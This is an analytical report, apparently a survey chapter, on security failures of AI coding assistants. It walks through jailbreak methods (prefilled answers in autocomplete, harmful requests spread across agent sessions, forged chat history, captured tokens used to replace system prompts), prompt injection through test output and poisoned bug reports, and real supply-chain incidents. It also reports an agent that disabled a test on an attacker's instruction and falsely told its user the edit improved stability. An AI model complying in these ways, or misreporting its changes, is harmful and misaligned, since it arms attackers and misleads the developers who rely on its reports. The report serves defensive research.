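A published secret becomes a security breach when an outsider finds and uses it. Apiiro needed three days to search GitHub, and an attacker could run much the same search. GitHub warns that outsiders typically exploit exposed secrets "in seconds". No theft appears in the accounts of Apiiro's research, but theft could go unnoticed because a login with the correct password can look like the owner's.

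Keeping the file off GitHub doesn't completely remove the danger. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) examines how developers store keys for services they connect to their assistants. It notes that malware can search predictable locations on a computer for plain-text credentials. Claude Code's settings file is in the same place in every project.

Apiiro advises anyone affected to start by replacing every password, token and key that the file has ever contained. Deleting the file leaves the secrets in the project's history and in forks, the copies that other people have made on GitHub. Apiiro found 211 forks that still contained secrets from 74 of the projects.

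To prevent new leaks, Cornelißen recommends using a variable's name in place of each secret in commands, so that Claude Code saves only the name. Cornelißen also suggests approving a general pattern instead of a full command. This keeps passwords out of the file, but it lets the agent run every command that matches the pattern, which may not be worth it if any of those commands are dangerous. A change to Claude Code would be better than either habit. None of the other 15 agents in Apiiro's comparison saves full commands in the project by default.

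Scanners provide some protection, though less than Cherny's advice suggests. Apiiro ran two popular scanners on the 1,122 files that contained secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643, but both missed 215, almost one in five. Like filters on a model's output, the scanners look mainly for known key formats, so they can miss a database password inside a command, which looks like an ordinary word. Cornelißen therefore advises teams to check that their scanner recognises passwords in commands and to include the assistants' folders in every scan.

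Registries can also scan what developers publish. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced automatic checks for embedded secrets in new extensions on Open VSX, a public registry of add-ons for code editors. The foundation also decided to make its own access tokens expire sooner. Earlier expiry would help with a token that stays in a public file for 217 days, though it does little against an outsider who finds one within minutes.

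## Harmful content refused in chat but produced elsewhere

Users who want a coding assistant to write something harmful will try every feature until one works. This makes them a different problem for vendors from developers who publish a password by accident, who would welcome a warning.

In 2025 Unit 42 found that a coding assistant, which it did not name, refused in chat to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail but gave instructions through autocomplete. The researchers wrote an imaginary conversation in the editor, in which a user asked the same question and the assistant had begun to answer. Autocomplete supplied the rest of the instructions. When the researchers left out the beginning of the answer, autocomplete wrote a refusal.

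So this product's autocomplete could refuse, but a few words from the user were enough to prevent a refusal. Unit 42 does not report how many times it tried, or whether chat and autocomplete ran on the same model.

### Why the refusal doesn't carry over

One likely reason is that refusal training, which relies mostly on conversations, works less well on code. Cheng and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, without a coding assistant. A well-known jailbreak (an input designed to get around a model's refusals) written in ordinary language never worked, but when they put the requests into code, up to 41.3% of the attempts succeeded. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ordinary-language jailbreak had been public since at least 2023 and OpenAI had had time to train against it. Still, the result shows that a model can have this weakness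 without an autocomplete feature.

Autocomplete makes the problem worse because it continues the text before the cursor. A chat model that refuses usually does so in its first sentence. In a code file, the user can write the first sentence of a helpful answer, which the tool would most naturally continue by helping further. When Cheng and colleagues left out the opening words of an answer, their success rate fell from 99.4% to 7.5% on GitHub Copilot and from 46.3% to 5.0% on Amazon Q. The tools mostly went back to suggesting ordinary code.

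Safety checks tend to evaluate one message at a time, which is a problem in agent mode. An agent may exchange many messages with its user and write several files before finishing a task, and the harmful purpose may not be obvious in any single message. A filter could then pass every message, much as a monitor could have approved each step of the RoguePilot attack.

### The 2024 tests of Copilot and Amazon Q

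Cheng and colleagues tested Copilot version 1.211.0 and Amazon Q version 1.12.0. They gave GPT-4 OpenAI's usage policy and had it write 80 requests that violated the policy, 20 in each of four categories: illegal content, hate speech, pornography and harmful content. They placed these requests in different parts of a Python project, let autocomplete continue, and averaged the results over five trials. GPT-4, again given the policy, also judged whether each answer violated it.

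| Where the request appeared | Copilot | Amazon Q | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a file's name | 72.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| In a second file | 52.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| In simple code | 99.4% | 46.3% | 36.5% |
| In more elaborate code | 41.3% | 22.3% | 41.3% |

The results for file names and second files show that a vendor can't protect autocomplete by checking only the code around the cursor, because a harmful request can be elsewhere in the context.

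The more elaborate code disguised the request better but worked less well on the two coding assistants. Cheng and colleagues think the assistants' weaker models could not follow it. If so, these products resisted the attack partly because their models did not understand the code, and a vendor that installed a better model would lose that protection.

When the researchers repeated the simple attack in Go, a less common programming language than Python, its success rate on Amazon Q rose from 46.3% to 71.3%. On Copilot, the rate hardly changed (98.8%). A vendor that tests its safeguards in one language may therefore overestimate how well they work in another.

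Amazon Q did noticeably better on pornography than on the other categories. It often stopped partway through a suggestion, apparently because a filter had detected the content. This suggests that even autocomplete, which must respond quickly, can run some useful checks on its output.

These figures rest on GPT-4's judgment of whether an answer broke a policy, which is a much lower standard than whether anyone could use it. The one GPT-4o answer the paper prints, about counterfeiting money, is two sentences of advice too general to help a counterfeiter. Cheng and colleagues did not test the chat features of Copilot or Amazon Q, so their experiment doesn't show that either product refuses in chat what it produces in the editor. They report no response from GitHub or Amazon. GitHub has since replaced the completion model they tested, so the 99.4% figure describes an older model.

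### Apex and GitHub's reply

In January 2025 the security company Apex reported two ways to manipulate Copilot, which Nelson covered for the news site Dark Reading in *New Jailbreaks Allow Users to Manipulate GitHub Copilot*. In the first, Apex researcher Fufu Shpigelman wrote a conversation in a code file in which a user asked for a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. Copilot suggested a refusal. Shpigelman replaced it with a sign of agreement, and Copilot then helped with the request. Unit 42 later demonstrated a similar method and presented the result as confirmation that another assistant had the same weakness.

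GitHub did not accept that this was a vulnerability and described it as "off-topic chat responses". It told Dark Reading that it was continuing to improve its measures against harmful output, but did not announce a specific fix.

"Off-topic" fairly describes bomb-making instructions in a programming tool, but it fits Apex's keylogger example less well, since writing a keylogger is a programming task. GitHub's position makes more sense as a claim about what counts as a security flaw. Companies normally use that term for something that lets one person access another person's data or account, and Shpigelman only obtained text in a file that Shpigelman controlled.

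The distinction affects who looks for these failures. GitHub's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, currently excludes Copilot conversations unrelated to programming. Its rules also direct researchers to report any vulnerability in autocomplete or the chat extension in Visual Studio Code to Microsoft, which maintains those features. GitHub asks users to report offensive content to its safety team, but an outside researcher who can expect a reward for finding a data leak has less reason to spend weeks on harmful output.

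### Refusals across a coding session

Agent mode has since given users another way around refusals. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, July 2026) compared chat with longer coding sessions in the same product. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Kumar and Maple kept the model, editor and settings the same throughout. The two researchers, from the Alan Turing Institute, used Copilot in Visual Studio Code with two models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash).

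The researchers took 204 harmful requests from three public collections. Of these, 78 concerned harmful programming tasks and the rest covered a wider range of subjects. Each model received every request, for 816 attempts per test. In direct chat, the models answered 8. When the same requests were part of a full coding workflow, spread over several messages, the models answered all 816, though the researchers supplied none of the answers.

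An answer counted only if it was specific, could be acted on and fulfilled the request. Two experts read all 816 answers from the coding workflow and independently judged that every one met this standard. This standard is much stricter than asking GPT-4 whether a text broke a policy.

The experiment also tests whether code alone is enough to get past a refusal. In two further tests, the requests appeared in a data file or as part of a single code edit, and the models again answered only 8 of 816. These four models seem to have withstood simple changes of format, which sometimes worked on GPT-4o in 2024. Their refusals failed in the longer session. Kumar and Maple argue that by then the model is trying to finish an engineering task and no longer treats the request as a question it could decline.

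The method could still fail sometimes, despite the result of 816 out of 816. The answers weren't independent tests, because the models produced many of them in batches within a session, and a model that had written one batch was probably more likely to write the next. Kumar and Maple also tested only Copilot, with models from two companies, and they note that vendors can change hosted models and filters without notice. These limits hardly weaken the main finding, because the contrast with direct chat is so large, but the rate could be different for Cursor or for a newer model.

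A model's refusal rate in chat does little to predict how it will behave as a coding agent. When tested with single requests, these four models refused about 99% of them. Kumar and Maple would keep such tests because they still identify models that fail even in chat. They recommend adding tests that cover a whole session and score the files the agent creates as well as its replies.

GitHub tests Copilot Chat for jailbreaks, hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and insecure code. For the safety tests, it writes hostile prompts and has AI systems score the responses. GitHub doesn't specify in its public description whether any of these tests span a full coding session.

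Kumar and Maple similarly propose that vendors inspect the files and data an agent writes, because the harmful text in their experiment appeared there, and that monitoring consider the session as a whole. This would change a filter like the one GitHub describes for its agents, which scans prompts and responses. If the filter scans only the agent's replies, harmful text in a file could get past it.

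Both measures have drawbacks. Reading every file an agent writes takes time and computing power, and people who test AI systems for safety have legitimate reasons to keep harmful examples in their projects. Kumar and Maple regard stopping misuse without blocking safety testing as an unsolved problem, and they did not test their proposals.

The Next Web's *Researchers broke GitHub Copilot’s safety by hiding harm in a workflow* reports that the researchers contacted Anthropic, Google and GitHub for comment. It mentions no reply or fix from any of them.

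### Keeping the conversation on the server

A chat feature can have a weakness much like autocomplete's if the user's software stores the conversation. Many AI services keep no record of earlier messages, so the user's software sends the entire conversation with every new request. A user who controls that software can insert a fake earlier reply in which the model appears to have agreed to help. The model cannot check whether it wrote that reply.

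Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* describes this attack and reports that it worked on most leading AI systems in early 2025. Microsoft allowed up to five tries per task and counted a success if any worked, so the results show that the attack could work but not how reliably.

The defence is fairly simple. A vendor can keep the conversation on its own server, where the user can't edit it, or sign each conversation cryptographically and reject any that someone has changed. Microsoft also recommends filtering the model's inputs and outputs, in case a forged conversation gets through.

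Microsoft says that "Copilot" keeps its conversations on the server and is not susceptible, but Microsoft uses that name for several products. In GitHub's 2025 example of a request from Visual Studio Code, the conversation came from the user's machine, so Microsoft's statement probably refers to its general chatbot and not to GitHub Copilot.

Even where a vendor adopts this defence, it protects only chat. Autocomplete works on the user's own file, and the user is entitled to write an imaginary conversation there. The defence would not have stopped Kumar and Maple's method either, because all the messages in their sessions were genuine. It also can't protect a freely downloadable model on the user's own computer, because the user controls all of the model's input.

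### Direct access to the model

Some users skip the assistant and talk to its model directly. Apex's second finding was a way to do this with Copilot. The researchers changed Copilot's settings to send its traffic through their own server, where they captured the token Copilot used to identify itself. With that token, they could use OpenAI's models without paying and without Copilot's usual limits. They could also read the system prompt, and Shpigelman said they could change it to ask for harmful content or anything else unrelated to code.

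Unit 42 used its small program, which posed as the editor, to confirm that another assistant could be misused in a similar way. The demonstration was harmless because the new system prompt only made the model talk like a pirate.

Replacing the system prompt does not undo a model's refusal training, and any filters on the vendor's server still apply to requests that pass through it. Neither Apex nor Unit 42 measured how much more harmful content a user could get this way. The increase may be small, because people who buy access to a model directly from its developer can usually write their own system prompt too. Going through a coding assistant instead mainly saves the user money, and it also hides their identity if the token belongs to someone else.

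A vendor can remove part of the problem by adding the system prompt on its own server and ignoring any that the user's software sends. Tokens that expire quickly also help.

GitHub called this second finding an "abuse issue" and said it was investing in preventing it. GitHub applies the same reasoning in its current bounty rules. If a customer finds a way to get more use out of Copilot than they paid for, GitHub handles it through customer support and pays no reward. A report can qualify for a reward if the flaw also lets someone use up another organisation's allowance or read another customer's usage or payment data.

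This line sensibly separates customers who cheat GitHub from those who harm other customers, but it has little to do with harmful content. Malware does the same harm whether a person requests it through their own token or a stolen one, although only using the stolen token crosses the boundary that GitHub's rules protect.

### Stolen and resold access

Unit 42 warned that criminals could steal the session tokens of coding assistants and sell access to the models behind them. Security researchers call the theft of paid access to a language model *LLMjacking*. Most documented cases involve cloud accounts and model keys, and it is usually unclear whether any of the access came from a coding assistant. But assistants do add to the supply of exposed keys, because they sometimes save keys in files that developers later publish.

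Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the case with the clearest link to harmful content. According to Microsoft, a group it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' login details from public sources and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Some members built tools to bypass the services' safeguards, and others sold access to those tools with instructions for producing forbidden material. The buyers made sexual images, many of celebrities who had not consented.

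Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and obtained a court order allowing it to seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators. Some members reacted to the first filings by blaming one another, and several apparently did so in messages to Microsoft's lawyers. Such a lawsuit can disrupt a group that is already selling access, but it can't prevent further thefts.

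Reports from 2026 describe a larger trade. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* covers research by Pillar Security, which had also reported the Rules File Backdoor. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI servers it had set up. It described a supply chain in which criminals look for exposed servers, check that they work and sell access to them. The session count indicates how actively attackers were searching, but not how many real companies lost access to an account, because the targets were decoys.

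*Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes malware that takes over Claude sessions after the user has logged in, so the attacker doesn't need a key or password. The attacker can then use up the victim's paid allowance. Stronger passwords offer little protection against this kind of theft.

The immediate cost to victims is the bill for the stolen access. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), based on work by its security company Mandiant, describes underground markets for access to models. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports from Google's findings that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. They included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) adds that some bills reached $1 million before the victim cut off access.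 One resale service, which Google believes ran on stolen keys, offered unlimited use for about $60 a month.

Reselling stolen access also makes harmful use harder to stop. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* notes that criminals use the stolen access to run proxy services, which pass other people's requests to the model. If a buyer asks for something forbidden, the vendor sees the request coming from the victim's account. If the vendor closes that account, the victim loses access and the buyer can continue through another stolen one.

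### How much harm the answers add

A model can break its rules without giving anyone a new ability to do harm. Instructions for a Molotov cocktail were available long before coding assistants existed, so Unit 42's demonstration is much stronger evidence about autocomplete than about the danger of petrol bombs. The Next Web mentions two topics from Kumar and Maple's examples, fooling a breathalyser and smuggling large amounts of cash out of the United States. A determined person could probably find advice on both with a search engine.

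None of these experiments compared the model's answers with what such a search would turn up, or tested whether the instructions work. Kumar and Maple's experts could judge that an answer was concrete and complete, but such an answer can still be wrong. The 816 answers therefore measure how willing the models were to help, which is only part of what determines the harm.

Malicious software is probably where a coding assistant adds most. The user gets a program instead of advice, and can run it, see what fails and ask for corrections, which is exactly the work that these assistants do well. A beginner who could never have adapted a published keylogger might manage it with such help. All 8 of the requests that Kumar and Maple's models answered in direct chat were also programming tasks, so refusal seems to be weakest in the area where the help is most useful. (Criminals have already used coding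 agents in real attacks.)

Some content is harmful regardless of what is already public. A new sexual image of a real person, like those Storm-2139's customers made, injures that person however many similar images exist. Hate speech and threats are much the same, because their harm comes from who receives them, not from any information they contain.

Blocking one assistant also achieves less if the user can easily switch to another model. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a freely available model and write its replies for it, and no vendor can stop them. Slow and expensive checks are therefore harder to justify for requests that such a model could answer equally well than for requests that only the best commercial models can answer correctly, such as a request for a working attack on well-defended software. For the same reason, a gap in refusals that produced little more than embarrassing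 text in 2024 becomes more dangerous when the vendor uses a more capable model for the same feature.

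## Unit tests as a route for misuse and as a weak check

Unit 42 lists chat, autocomplete and unit-test writing among the features that users and attackers could misuse. It demonstrated misuse of chat and autocomplete but published no example involving tests, and nobody else seems to have shown an assistant writing a malicious unit test. The nearest public cases are an agent that disabled a test on a stranger's instructions and a testing library that printed an instruction for agents to delete code. There is much better evidence that passing tests can give false reassurance about code an attacker has influenced.

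### Running a test runs its code

A unit test runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, so on a developer's computer it can usually read the same files and contact the same servers as the developer. If the assistant in Unit 42's scraped-posts demonstration had put the backdoor in a test instead of the analysis program, the attacker would have gained access as soon as the developer ran the tests, even if nobody ever used the program. Many projects also run their tests automatically on a server whenever someone proposes a change, and that server may hold keys for publishing the software.

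An attacker might well prefer to contaminate a test, because developers probably read tests less carefully than the code they ship, and odd-looking data is normal in a test file. In agent mode, the assistant runs the tests itself after many of its changes, so developers have an obvious reason to approve the test command permanently. Running the tests was also the riskiest task in *Beyond the Payload*.

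A demonstration by the AI security group 0DIN shows how little an agent may notice. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, Claude Code followed the setup instructions for a project that contained no obviously malicious code, met a routine error and ran the suggested fix. The fix started a script that fetched a hidden command from the internet and ran it, which gave the attacker control of the machine. The attack used setup steps and not tests, but an agent that runs a failing test and then tries the fix suggested in the error message could be compromised in the same way.

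Test output can carry an attack too, because an agent reads it to decide what to do next. In May 2026 Johannes Link, the developer of the Java testing library jqwik, released a version that printed an instruction for coding agents to delete the project's jqwik tests and code. *protestware for coding agents* (2026) explains that control characters erased the line from an ordinary terminal before a person could read it. The line remained in logs, in editors' test panels and in the output agents receive. A user found it two days after the release, when an automatic update brought in the new version.

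Link's release notes discouraged people from using the new version with coding agents. Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection*, which relays an Ars Technica report, describes the hidden instruction as undocumented and adds that Claude Code flagged it. Link was protesting against AI-assisted coding and did not try to steal anything. But a criminal who took over a popular testing library could use the same method, and might choose a less suspicious action than deleting everything.

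### Tests that approve the code's faults

An assistant that writes tests for existing code has to infer what the code should do, often mainly from what the code already does. Pitt BIOSC 1640's *Hazards of LLM-Generated Unit Tests*, a university course page, gives the example of a function that wrongly returns zero for division by zero. An assistant will probably write a test that expects zero, which passes and makes the mistake look deliberate.

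*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that a model was less accurate at recognising a correct expected result when the code it was given contained a bug. When asked to explain one wrong answer, the model reasoned from the faulty code.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured the effect on whole tests in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*. They took 318 Java functions affected by 233 real bugs, each in a faulty and a corrected version, and had 11 models write tests from one version or the other. They ran every test on both versions. A test that passes on the faulty version and fails on the corrected one counts the buggy behavior as correct, while a test with the opposite results exposes the bug.

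When the models worked from faulty code, 3.84% of their tests accepted the faulty behavior and 2.98% exposed the bug. When they worked from the corrected code, 0.46% accepted the faulty behavior and 8.51% exposed the bug. Most of the remaining tests passed on both versions, since a bug often affects only a few inputs. An earlier study exaggerated the problem by counting every test that passed on faulty code as misled. Zhao and colleagues found that about 94% of those tests also passed on the corrected code.

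Models that reasoned at length before answering did worse on faulty code. On average, 4.61% of their tests treated the bug as correct behavior, compared with 2.94% for models that answered directly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that understands code better may also reproduce its faults more faithfully. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

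The bugs in this experiment were accidental, so it doesn't measure the effect of planted ones. A planted weakness could be more misleading, because its author can choose names and comments that make it look like intended behavior. If a developer then asks the assistant to test the code, the tests may pass and make the weakness look verified.

### A test that always passes

An attacker can also disable a working test. Dziemian and colleagues describe an example from their public competition, in which attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.51% of the time overall. A user asked an agent to contribute to an open-source database driver, the software that connects a program to its database. The attacker had planted a fake task for contributors in the project's documentation, claiming that one test was unreliable and asking for a change that would make it pass every time. The attacker had also forged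 a notice that the user had already authorised such changes. The agent edited the test and told the user that the change made the test more stable.

The request was plausible because tests that fail at random are a nuisance, and developers sometimes switch them off. The request adds no malicious code to the project, so a security scanner has nothing to find. The attacker benefits later, when a harmful change gets through because the test can no longer fail.

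How much an attacker gains from disabling a test depends on what the test checks. The one in this example seems to have checked how the driver handles missing values, which is useful to the project but does little for security. Disabling a test that checks who may log in would help an attacker much more. The example shows that an agent can disable a test and justify it falsely, but one success is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

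### Patches that pass the tests

Malicious code can pass unit tests even when nobody has tampered with the tests. Several research groups have studied this with program-repair agents, which read a bug report, change the code and submit the change as a patch. A project normally runs its existing tests on the patch, and some projects accept it automatically if all the tests pass.

*When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWExploit, a system that rewrites genuine bug reports to mislead AI coding agents. The new report still describes the real bug, but it adds false technical details that lead the agent to write extra, vulnerable code that runs only under a certain condition. The patch fixes the bug, and it passes the project's tests because they never meet that condition.

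The researchers tested three agents and five models, in twelve combinations, on a benchmark of 300 real bugs. The models were versions of Claude Sonnet from 3.5 to 4 and two Gemini models. Depending on the combination, 10% to 48% of the patches fixed the bug and passed the tests. Of these patches, 71% to 91% contained the vulnerability.

The 91% comes from a combination that repaired only 11% of the bugs, or about 33. Claude Sonnet 4 with a simple agent called mini-SWE-agent gave a more worrying result. It repaired 48% of the bugs, as many as it did with honest reports, and 78% of those repairs were vulnerable. So in about 37% of all attempts, the project would have received a working but vulnerable repair.

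A patch counted as vulnerable if it contained code that the security scanner Bandit flags as dangerous and if other code called that code. Chen and colleagues tried to trigger the vulnerabilities with a harmless command that created a folder, and succeeded with 10% to 73% of the patches that had passed the tests. They regard these figures as minimums because they could not try every possible input. Since they used Bandit to identify vulnerable patches, a project that ran this scanner on each patch should have received a warning about the vulnerable ones.

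Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar experiment in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*. They wrote five misleading reports for each of 150 real bugs, 750 in total. Each of the five aimed at a different weakness, such as running an outsider's commands or protecting sensitive data with an outdated method. The researchers gave all the reports to mini-SWE-agent with three newer models.

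| Model | Patch passed the tests | Patch contained the planted flaw | Both | Share of passing patches with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% | 83% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% | 76% |

Altogether, about 1,160 of the 2,250 attempts produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the flaw. The evidence that these flaws worked is stronger than in the SWExploit experiment, because the researchers also checked them by triggering a harmless effect in an isolated environment.

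The misleading reports hardly affected the agents' ability to repair bugs, so a maintainer would not have noticed a drop in quality. GPT-5-Mini even repaired more bugs with the misleading reports (63.5%) than with the honest ones (55.3%). Trad and colleagues think the extra instructions in the misleading reports may have helped it.

The researchers kept only reports that had already made an agent running another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, insert the flaw. The success rates are therefore probably higher than a first attempt would achieve. But a real attacker can also test reports beforehand, and these reports worked on three models without being adjusted for them.

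Trad and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.5 on the 206 reports that had made all three other models insert the flaw. In 85.4% of these cases, Opus's patch passed the tests and contained the flaw. They suggest that better coding models may be easier to mislead because they follow instructions well. The evidence for this is weak, since they gave Opus only the most effective attacks.

The same model had resisted 99.5% of attempts in the public competition. The choice of attacks explains part of the difference, but the role of the planted text probably matters too. The competition's attackers had to turn the agent away from its user's request, whereas a repair agent is supposed to do what the bug report asks and so has less reason to distrust it. Rules files are hard to defend for much the same reason.

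Both experiments relied on the projects' existing tests, not on tests written by an assistant. These tests check that a repair works and hasn't broken anything else. The people who wrote them had no reason to look for an extra feature that nobody had asked for.

### One input in four billion

More tests of the same kind don't solve this. Suppose a function takes a 32-bit integer and fails on only one of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. If a developer tests it with 100 different random values, the chance of hitting the bad one is 100/2³², or about 2 in 100 million. Even with a billion different random values, the developer would miss it about three times out of four.

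If each test took a millionth of a second, a computer could try every value of a 32-bit number in 72 minutes. But a function that takes two such numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all would take about 585,000 years. Most real functions accept text or files, which allow far more possibilities.

A coverage report records which lines and branches of a program ran during the tests, so it can reveal the problem even when no test triggers it. If the function's misbehaviour has its own branch, the report will show that the branch never ran in those 100 tests. A reviewer can then read the branch and ask why it exists. A coverage report might well have exposed SWExploit's vulnerabilities, which were in branches that the tests never entered. Chen and colleagues did not try this, but they recommend testing a wider range of inputs or restricting the new branches that a patch may add.

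Large projects contain many lines that no test runs, most of them harmless code for handling rare errors. A reviewer therefore needs a coverage report limited to the lines a patch has changed, or they will miss a suspicious branch among thousands of others. Coverage also doesn't help find a flaw in a line that runs every time. For example, if a program protects passwords with an outdated method, every login test runs that line and passes.

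An assistant asked to raise a project's coverage may even remove the clue by writing a test that enters the unused branch and records whatever happens as the expected result. The coverage report then shows nothing unusual, and the test passes when the code misbehaves. Running the branch may still be useful. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) points out that tests that run more of a faulty program could expose the fault, even if the model has misunderstood what the program should do. For example, the program might crash.

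### Independent tests and isolated runs

The most direct remedy for tests that copy a program's faults is to write them from a description of what the program should do. Zhao and colleagues tried to automate this by having a model read a faulty function, describe its purpose, and then write tests from the description with the function removed. For comparison, they also had the model write tests with both the function and the description, and with neither. In every case, the model could still see the function's name and inputs and the surrounding code.

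| What the model saw | Tests that approved the bug | Tests that exposed the bug | Functions, out of 318, with at least one test that exposed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty function | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Faulty function and description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |

The description helped much more when the models couldn't see the faulty function. The models even exposed bugs in more functions when they had neither the function nor a description than when they could read the faulty code. But the best method still found bugs in only 73 of the 318 functions. The model also derives the description from the code, so the description isn't fully independent and may present a well-disguised weakness as part of the function's purpose. A person who knows what the program is for would be a better source for the description.

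AI-written tests can outperform human-written ones. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), they caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. The comparison favoured the AI, because it received extra context, whereas people had written their tests for general purposes. Still, the result suggests that how well a test writer knows the intended behaviour can matter more than whether the writer is a person.

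A project can protect its existing tests by running them from a copy that the agent can't edit. This would defeat the attack in the competition example, at least until someone accepted the edited test into the protected copy. Agents often have good reasons to change tests, so a person needs to review those changes separately and compare what each test could catch before and after the change.

Independent tests still mostly check that a program does what it should and rarely check that it does nothing else, so they can miss a backdoor. Scanners and AI reviewers look for dangerous code directly, but Trad and colleagues found that they missed a lot of it. Among the patches that passed the tests and contained a planted flaw, Bandit flagged only 10% to 13%, and Semgrep, another scanner, 32% to 40%. Bandit's usefulness against SWExploit therefore doesn't extend to other attacks.

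The best reviewer the researchers tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified 75.8% of cases correctly when it read the bug report, the patch and the scanners' findings together. In 359 of 600 sampled flawed patches that AI reviewers had accepted, the reviewer had mistaken the malicious code for part of an ordinary repair or feature, which a human reviewer could easily do too.

Running tests in an isolated environment, without the developer's keys or open internet access, limits what a contaminated test can steal or damage. This is worth doing even when the tests look harmless, because they can run code elsewhere in the project that nobody has read. But isolation does not reveal planted code that stays inactive during the tests, and that code will still be there when the program runs outside that environment. The agent also has to read the test results, so a hidden instruction like jqwik's can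 still reach it.

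## Attacks on real targets

The attacks on repair agents and tests, like most of the cases so far, took place in researchers' own experiments. Such a demonstration shows that an attack is possible. The researchers choose the target and settings, can repeat the attack to measure how often it works, and usually tell the vendor before publishing. In an observed attack, someone uses the method on people who did not consent. Attackers have to get into unfamiliar systems, make the AI tool do what they want there, and collect the results without being stopped. Investigators have only one outcome to study, and often only part of the evidence.

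Amazon Q, the coding assistant made by Amazon's cloud company AWS, has been the target of both demonstrations and a real attack. In July 2025, an outsider put destructive instructions into the released product. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) responded to demonstrations by Johann Rehberger, who had shown that planted text, even invisible text, could steer the assistant. AWS pointed out that these attacks need an open chat session in which the assistant reads a malicious file, although some commands for reading files ran without the user's approval.

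That incident is one of four observed attacks in which AI tools had very different parts:

| Attack | Whose AI tool | What the attacker wanted from it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | The victims' | Deleting files and cloud resources | None, according to AWS |
| Extortion campaign, July 2025 | The attacker's | Breaking in, choosing data, setting ransoms | Data from at least 17 organisations |
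| Nx, August 2025 | The victims' | Finding secrets on their computers | Credentials and private code |
| Binance, October 2026 | The victim's | Reaching two more engineers' computers | About $6.3 billion |

### Amazon Q

The Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code is open source, so anyone can propose changes to it. Someone who took responsibility for the attack told the news site 404 Media that they had proposed a change on 13 July 2025 and had then received "admin credentials on a silver platter". SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* relays this account and dates the altered release, version 1.84.0, to 17 July. The release contained instructions for the assistant to wipe the user's files and cloud resources.

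AWS's explanation is compatible with the intruder's. According to its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token in the system that builds the extension had more permissions than it should have. The intruder used the token to add code to the project, and the next release automatically included that code.

The added code ran when the extension started. It was supposed to call Amazon Q's command-line tool, but Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that a syntax error made the call fail. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had changed nothing in customers' systems. It replaced the token, withdrew the release and published a clean version. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension, but that total covers every version since its launch, so it doesn't show how many people received the altered one.

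So the assistant did nothing in this attack, and the intruder hardly needed it. An extension runs code on the user's machine, so anyone who can change it can add an ordinary program that deletes files. That would be more reliable than asking a language model, which might refuse. Instructions in plain English might get past a scanner that looks for malicious code, but the intruder's main aim seems to have been publicity. BeyondMachines, which reports on security incidents, writes that the intruder contacted 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". Someone with that aim might have made the syntax error on purpose.

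AWS changed its description of the incident within days. thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) is a copy of the bulletin as AWS first published it on 23 July. In it, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" a change and that the issue had not affected end users. The version of 25 July acknowledges that AWS had distributed the malicious code and that it was still present in existing installations. It is possible under either account that nobody lost any data, but a customer who read only the first would have had little reason to suspect that the code was on their computer.

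In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed that commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run automatically if a user opened the project and chose to trust it. Exploiting this flaw wouldn't require manipulating the model either.

### Nx

Nx is a tool for building software, and developers download it from npm about 4.6 million times a week, according to Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. On 21 August 2025, a change to the project introduced a flaw into one of its automated GitHub workflows. Attackers exploited the flaw by proposing a change of their own and obtained the token that Nx's developers used to publish packages, according to BeyondMachines. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, dates the start of the attack to about 22:32 UTC on 26 August. The malicious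 versions of Nx stayed available for just over five hours.

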